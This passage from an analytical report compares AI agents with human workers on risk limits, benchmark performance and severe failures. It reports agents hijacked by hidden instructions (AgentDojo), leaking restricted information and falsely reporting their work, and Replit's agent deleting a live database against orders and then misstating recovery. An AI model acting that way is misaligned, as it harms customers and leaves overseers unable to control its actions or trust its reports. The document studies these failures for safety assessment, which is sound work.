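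Developers also measure added risk against different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found that these include human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. They warn that total risk can rise without anyone noticing. If two rivals take turns releasing models, and each allows itself 10% more risk than the other's latest model, the risk more than doubles after eight releases.

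*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. None of the 12 developers stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

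xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did publish numerical limits. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a model could go into use only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

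The framework doesn't link either limit to an amount of harm. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions, and each rewording has an independent 1 in 20 chance of working, someone who tries 14 wordings will probably get an answer. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version with the same limits, calls them "near-meaningless".

The limits did not cover agents' actions either. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with almost no harmful requests in conversation but had a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents. On AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in the material an agent reads can hijack it, 33% of attacks succeeded. The AgentDojo result should worry an insurer, because anyone can hide an instruction in a repair invoice.

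xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, no longer gives these numbers. It refers to risk tiers and "appropriate safety margins" without giving figures for them. A developer that sets its own limit can also remove it, which is a reason to have a public authority set the limit.

### Do absolute limits suit office work?

An absolute limit makes little sense for ordinary office mistakes. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would be 1/300 of the clerks' 3% error rate. It would keep out the insurer's agent, even though the agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks.

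The case for an absolute limit is stronger for failures that a company or customer could not recover from, such as the loss of every record or the refusal of urgent medical treatment. There are few enough of these to list, and requiring agents to cause them half as often as clerks do is of little use if nobody knows how often clerks cause them. But an absolute limit can still backfire. If employees delete the wrong database once in 10,000 deletions and the limit for agents is one in a million, an agent that does so once in 100,000 will fail, and the work will stay with employees who make the mistake ten times as often.

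The unit in which risk is measured also matters. Aviation counts failures per flight hour. A clerk decides 20 claims in an eight-hour day, while an agent decides about 400 an hour, so a limit of one severe failure in 10,000 hours would allow the clerk one per 25,000 claims and the agent one per four million. A limit per claim would hold both to the same failure rate.

Even if the risk to each person is within the limit, the total harm can be large. Suppose 50 million people have health insurance from companies that share one agent. If each person's yearly risk of dying because of a wrong refusal is 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable by the British standard, but about 50 people will die every year. The Health and Safety Executive dealt with a similar problem in industry by adding a limit for disasters. It treats an accident that could kill 50 or more people at once as intolerable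 if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. A widely shared agent would also need a limit on total harm.

Britain's approach seems the easiest of the older ones to adapt to office work, because most of it concerns risks between intolerable and negligible. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. A second backup that costs $2,000 a year and removes 90% of the risk is clearly worth buying, but another safeguard that costs $50,000 and removes most of the remaining $1,000 in expected loss is not. The company can make these decisions with rough estimates, whereas a single pass mark of one in a million would require a precision it does not have.

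### What would settle whether regulators should use them

An absolute limit on risk is useful only if different assessors can agree on whether an agent meets it. A regulator could test this by giving five independent teams the same agent, the same records and three months to estimate the chance of several named disasters. If their estimates were within a factor of three, the limit would be workable. If they differed by a factor of 100, companies could pass by choosing a lenient assessor, and the regulator would do better to require particular safeguards, such as backups and spending limits.

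The regulator would also have to compare the teams' estimates with what happened later, because the teams could agree and still be wrong. For a rare disaster, one insurer's records would not be enough for this comparison, but a whole industry's could be. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a safety case that puts the yearly chance of a ruinous failure at no more than 1 in 10,000. The industry should then have, on average, at most one such failure in ten years. If failures were independent, the chance of three in the first year would be less than 1 in 6,000. If three did happen, either the safety cases were badly wrong or they had left out a shared fault that hit all three companies. To make this comparison, the regulator would need every company to report severe failures and near misses, including those that its employees caused.

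Those reports would also show how often people cause the same disasters. If employees already do so less than once in a million tasks, a limit at that level would not delay any benefits. If they do so once in 10,000, then before choosing that limit the public should know how many disasters would happen while companies waited for an agent that could meet it.

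## How do AI agents compare with human workers, on average and at their worst?

A human benchmark is useful only if somebody has measured how well people and agents do the same work. Researchers have good data on the typical quality of agents' work, some on how safely agents handle information, and almost none on how often agents or people cause disasters.

### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index*, including product animations, floor plans and data visualisations. Freelancers had already completed most of them for clients on the hiring platform Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

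The agent gets the brief and the input files. Three human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's score is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model of that name in November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

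Some of this increase came from better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first tests gave agents one hour per project and little relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work before they submitted it. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even with more time and software, so better models probably account for most of the rise.

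The test compares each agent's work with finished human work that met the brief, so it leaves out freelancers who missed the deadline or whose clients rejected the result. A score of 41.3% therefore does not mean that a freelancer would score 100%. If a second group of equally skilled freelancers did all 240 projects and the judges accepted 80% of their work, an agent would need to score only 80% to match them. Mazeika and colleagues did not run that comparison.

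### Professional tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals devised the tasks from their own work and supplied the human answers. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human's and the model's work without being told which was which. In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

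On this measure, both sides get credit for a tie. In February 2026 the leading model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, for a score of 74%. Two equally good workers who tied that often would each score 57%, so the model was already ahead of the professionals. With GPT-5.5, the graders preferred the human's work only about 15% of the time.

More recent results lack a human comparison. In July 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported only scores from GDPval-AA v2, the firm Artificial Analysis's version of the test, which rates models on an Elo scale, as in chess. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Sol's work would beat Astra's about 56% of the time, but that does not show how often either model would beat a professional.

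### Why one model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 did better than professionals on one test and failed almost everything on the other:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Mostly real freelance projects | Tasks that experts devised from their work |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Typical output | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
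| What judges decide | Whether a client would accept the work as at least as good | Which piece of work is better, or whether they tie |
| GPT-5.5's score | 6.3% | 84.9% |

The type of output probably matters most. Brand and Burnham note that models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text. The agents also had to use free programs such as GIMP, because Photoshop does not run on the system the testers gave them. Project length seems to matter less, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer.

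Of the two tests, GDPval is closer to an insurer's work. One of its tasks is to compile a report on an insurance claim from two investigators' notes. But in both tests, the agent gets complete instructions and never talks to a client or colleague. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing, whereas a new clerk could ask a colleague.

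The tests also depend on judges who look closely. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety had adjusted to match human judgments of older models gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human judges. A company that lets one AI approve another's work could overrate that work too.

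### What makes a human baseline fair

In 2025 Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used in AI evaluations and found shortcomings in the methods. A fair baseline needs suitable people with realistic time, tools and pay. In the MAI-DxO study, for instance, physicians did better when they could use references.

GDPval's professionals averaged 14 years' experience and had a record of recognition and promotion. The freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. Both groups are probably better than the average worker, so an agent that falls slightly short of them might still meet an average-human standard. The two groups are closer to the careful and competent clerk, though they were not chosen to represent that benchmark.

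Both tests rely on self-reported hours, so the time comparison is rough. The freelancers had good reason to work carefully, because most of the projects were for paying clients. GDPval's professionals were also well paid, and they knew others would review their work. A clerk's twentieth file on a Friday afternoon may be worse than either group's work. An insurer that wants to know whether an agent matches its staff should therefore compare them on ordinary files from ordinary days, including the ones the staff got wrong.

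### Finishing a task and doing it safely

An agent can do everything a customer asked and still cause harm, for example by revealing someone else's private information. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea in June 2026. The institutes gave three unnamed agents 12 ordinary tasks, such as welcoming new employees, answering a customer about a late delivery and handling a refund, and nobody tried to hack the agents.

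Each agent attempted each task ten times at each institute. An AI judge checked every attempt against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some about doing the task correctly and others about protecting information. Depending on the agent and the set of tasks, 16.7% to 58.3% of attempts in Singapore and 15.0% to 35.0% in Korea were fully correct and fully safe. Across all the attempts that Baek and colleagues counted, the share was about 27%.

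These rates are low partly because an attempt must meet every criterion to count. The agents met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria. If an agent meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 35% of its attempts will meet all ten. Some errors were also much less serious than others.

But agents that completed a task correctly did not always do so safely. In the delivery task, a pushy customer demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. In Singapore, two of the agents met every correctness criterion in all ten attempts but broke at least one safety rule each time, while the third agent never broke any.

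Some agents also gave false accounts of their work. In the refund task, one noted that it must not tell the customer about the company's internal risk flags, listed them in its message anyway, and then reported that it had not revealed them. In a flight-booking task, an agent reported a payment confirmation that never appeared on its screen and put the unconfirmed flights in a calendar. A supervisor who read only the agents' reports would have missed both mistakes.

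The institutes did not ask any people to do the tasks. Human reviewers only checked the AI judge's grades on a tenth of the attempts. The test therefore shows that these agents often mishandle information, but not whether they do so more often than customer service staff, who can also give in to a pushy customer.

Anyone who adds a human group will need to give people and agents the same software and simulated customers. On the same six tasks, the best agent was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of attempts in Singapore's version of the test and 35.0% in Korea's. If people had taken one version and agents the other, the difference between the versions could have been mistaken for a difference in ability.

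Safety can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the next model, Astra, had a failure rate of 2.4% on an internal safety test of computer use, down from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke bad behaviour, so Astra's failure rate in an office would probably be lower. OpenAI published no human result for comparison.

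### Severe failures

GDPval gives a rare estimate of how often a model's work is dangerously bad. Experts reviewed the answers on which GPT-5 had lost to a human and rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so a little under 2% of all its answers were catastrophic, if none of the others were. GDPval reports no such rating for the professionals' work. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and its answers were documents that a person could read before using, unlike an agent's actions.

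In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

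In December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that shows cloud customers their costs. The Financial Times reported that the agent decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, which interrupted the service for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon called this user error, because the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool.

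People have caused very similar accidents. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, meant to clear a directory on a spare database server but ran the command on the main one. Several backup methods turned out not to work, and GitLab lost about six hours of customers' data. A month later an Amazon employee mistyped a command and removed too many servers, disrupting a large part of the web for about four hours.

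The people made slips, whereas Replit's agent acted against an explicit instruction and Kiro chose a drastic way to do a legitimate job. An "Are you sure?" prompt might have stopped the GitLab engineer, who didn't know they were on the wrong server, but it would probably not stop an agent that had planned the deletion. Narrower permissions could have prevented all four accidents.

These cases cannot show whether agents or people are more dangerous, because nobody knows how many similar tasks each completed safely. Suppose that in one year agents destroyed 20 live databases and people destroyed 60. If agents had made one million deletions and people ten million, the agents' accident rate would be more than three times the human rate, at 20 per million against 6. With those deletion totals reversed, it would be a thirtieth of the human rate. News reports do not give a reliable count of accidents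 either, because journalists are more likely to write about a rogue agent than a careless employee, and companies may not disclose either kind of accident.

### Are people extremely reliable?

People rarely make disastrous mistakes, which is one reason to suspect that agents are worse. *Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay from the time of the language model GPT-3, points out that Americans drive about 100 million miles for each death on the road. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, only one decision in ten billion is fatal. By a similar calculation, airline pilots make a fatal mistake about once in a billion chances. The essay argues that AI tests mostly measure average performance, while many jobs require an AI to match people's worst-case performance.

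The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a decision. Several readers objected that a driver can correct most bad decisions a moment later. If a driver faces a life-or-death choice only once in 1,000 miles, the fatal error rate is one in 100,000, which is 100,000 times higher than the essay's figure. An error rate for office work would have the same problem, since each keystroke, each file or each irreversible action could count as a decision.

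Other readers attributed human reliability to the systems around people. Engineers design roads so that small steering errors do not matter, and surgeons have spent generations making operations safer. Jobs have also developed around the mistakes people tend to make. An office may have a rule against opening strange attachments but none against inventing a colleague's email address, which agents in the Singapore–Korea test did several times. One reply was that this makes no difference to an employer, because replacing people with agents is still dangerous if people are reliable with the existing safeguards and agents are not.

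Driverless cars, the essay's main example, have since become much safer. Waymo's record on city streets shows that a machine can match human reliability in at least one dangerous job, after years of work on that job alone. A general-purpose agent starting a new office task hasn't had that kind of preparation.

### How a worse agent can improve a team

An agent that makes severe mistakes more often than a person can still make the work safer if the person catches enough of those mistakes. Suppose clerks working alone cause a severe failure in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and an agent would cause 5. If a clerk has to approve each action the agent proposes, the pair causes fewer severe failures than the clerk alone if the clerk catches more than 80% of the agent's severe mistakes. The pair's rate is 0.5 per 10,000 if the clerk catches 90% of them and 1.5 if the clerk catches 70%.

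Radpour's case for using AI as a second check relies on the same difference between human and AI errors, but here a person checks the AI. An experienced clerk who would never delete live records may notice at once that an agent is about to delete them. A false report that a payment has gone through is much harder to notice because it looks exactly like a true one, so the clerk needs to see what the agent did as well as what it reported.

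Checking also takes time. For GDPval tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time an expert would need to review a model's answer and redo the work if it was not good enough. Ignoring the few minutes the model takes, this is

R + (1 − w)H

where R is the time to review an answer, H is the time to do the task without help, and w is the chance that the model's answer is good enough. With R at 109 minutes, H at 404 and w at 39% for GPT-5, the expert needs about 355 minutes, a saving of 12%. If w is 60%, the saving is about a third.

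The formula assumes that the expert always recognises a bad answer and never produces one. It also leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. A company could save more time by reviewing less, but if the clerk in the earlier example then caught only 70% of the agent's severe mistakes, the clerk and agent together would be more dangerous than the clerk alone.

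### The missing measurement

None of these studies gives the number of severe failures per task for agents and people doing the same job. Researchers could start cheaply by giving the Singapore–Korea tasks to human workers. If 30 customer service and office workers each did all 12 tasks, they would make 360 attempts, as many as the three agents made at each institute. That would show whether people also give in to the pushy customer, but would reveal little about disasters that happen once in 100,000 tasks.

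Researchers have to measure rates of rare, severe failures in real work. If people cause a severe failure once in 100,000 tasks and agents do so twice as often, researchers would need about 2.3 million tasks from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If agents did so ten times as often, they would need about 100,000 tasks from each group.

Companies that host databases may already have the records for one such comparison. If customers gave their agents separate accounts, the companies could use their logs to count how many deletions came from agents and how many from people. For each group, they could also count how often live data was destroyed, how often it was restored from a backup and how often a safeguard blocked the command. They would need to compare similar databases and similar permissions, because a customer may trust agents only with test data and leave the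 riskiest work to senior engineers.
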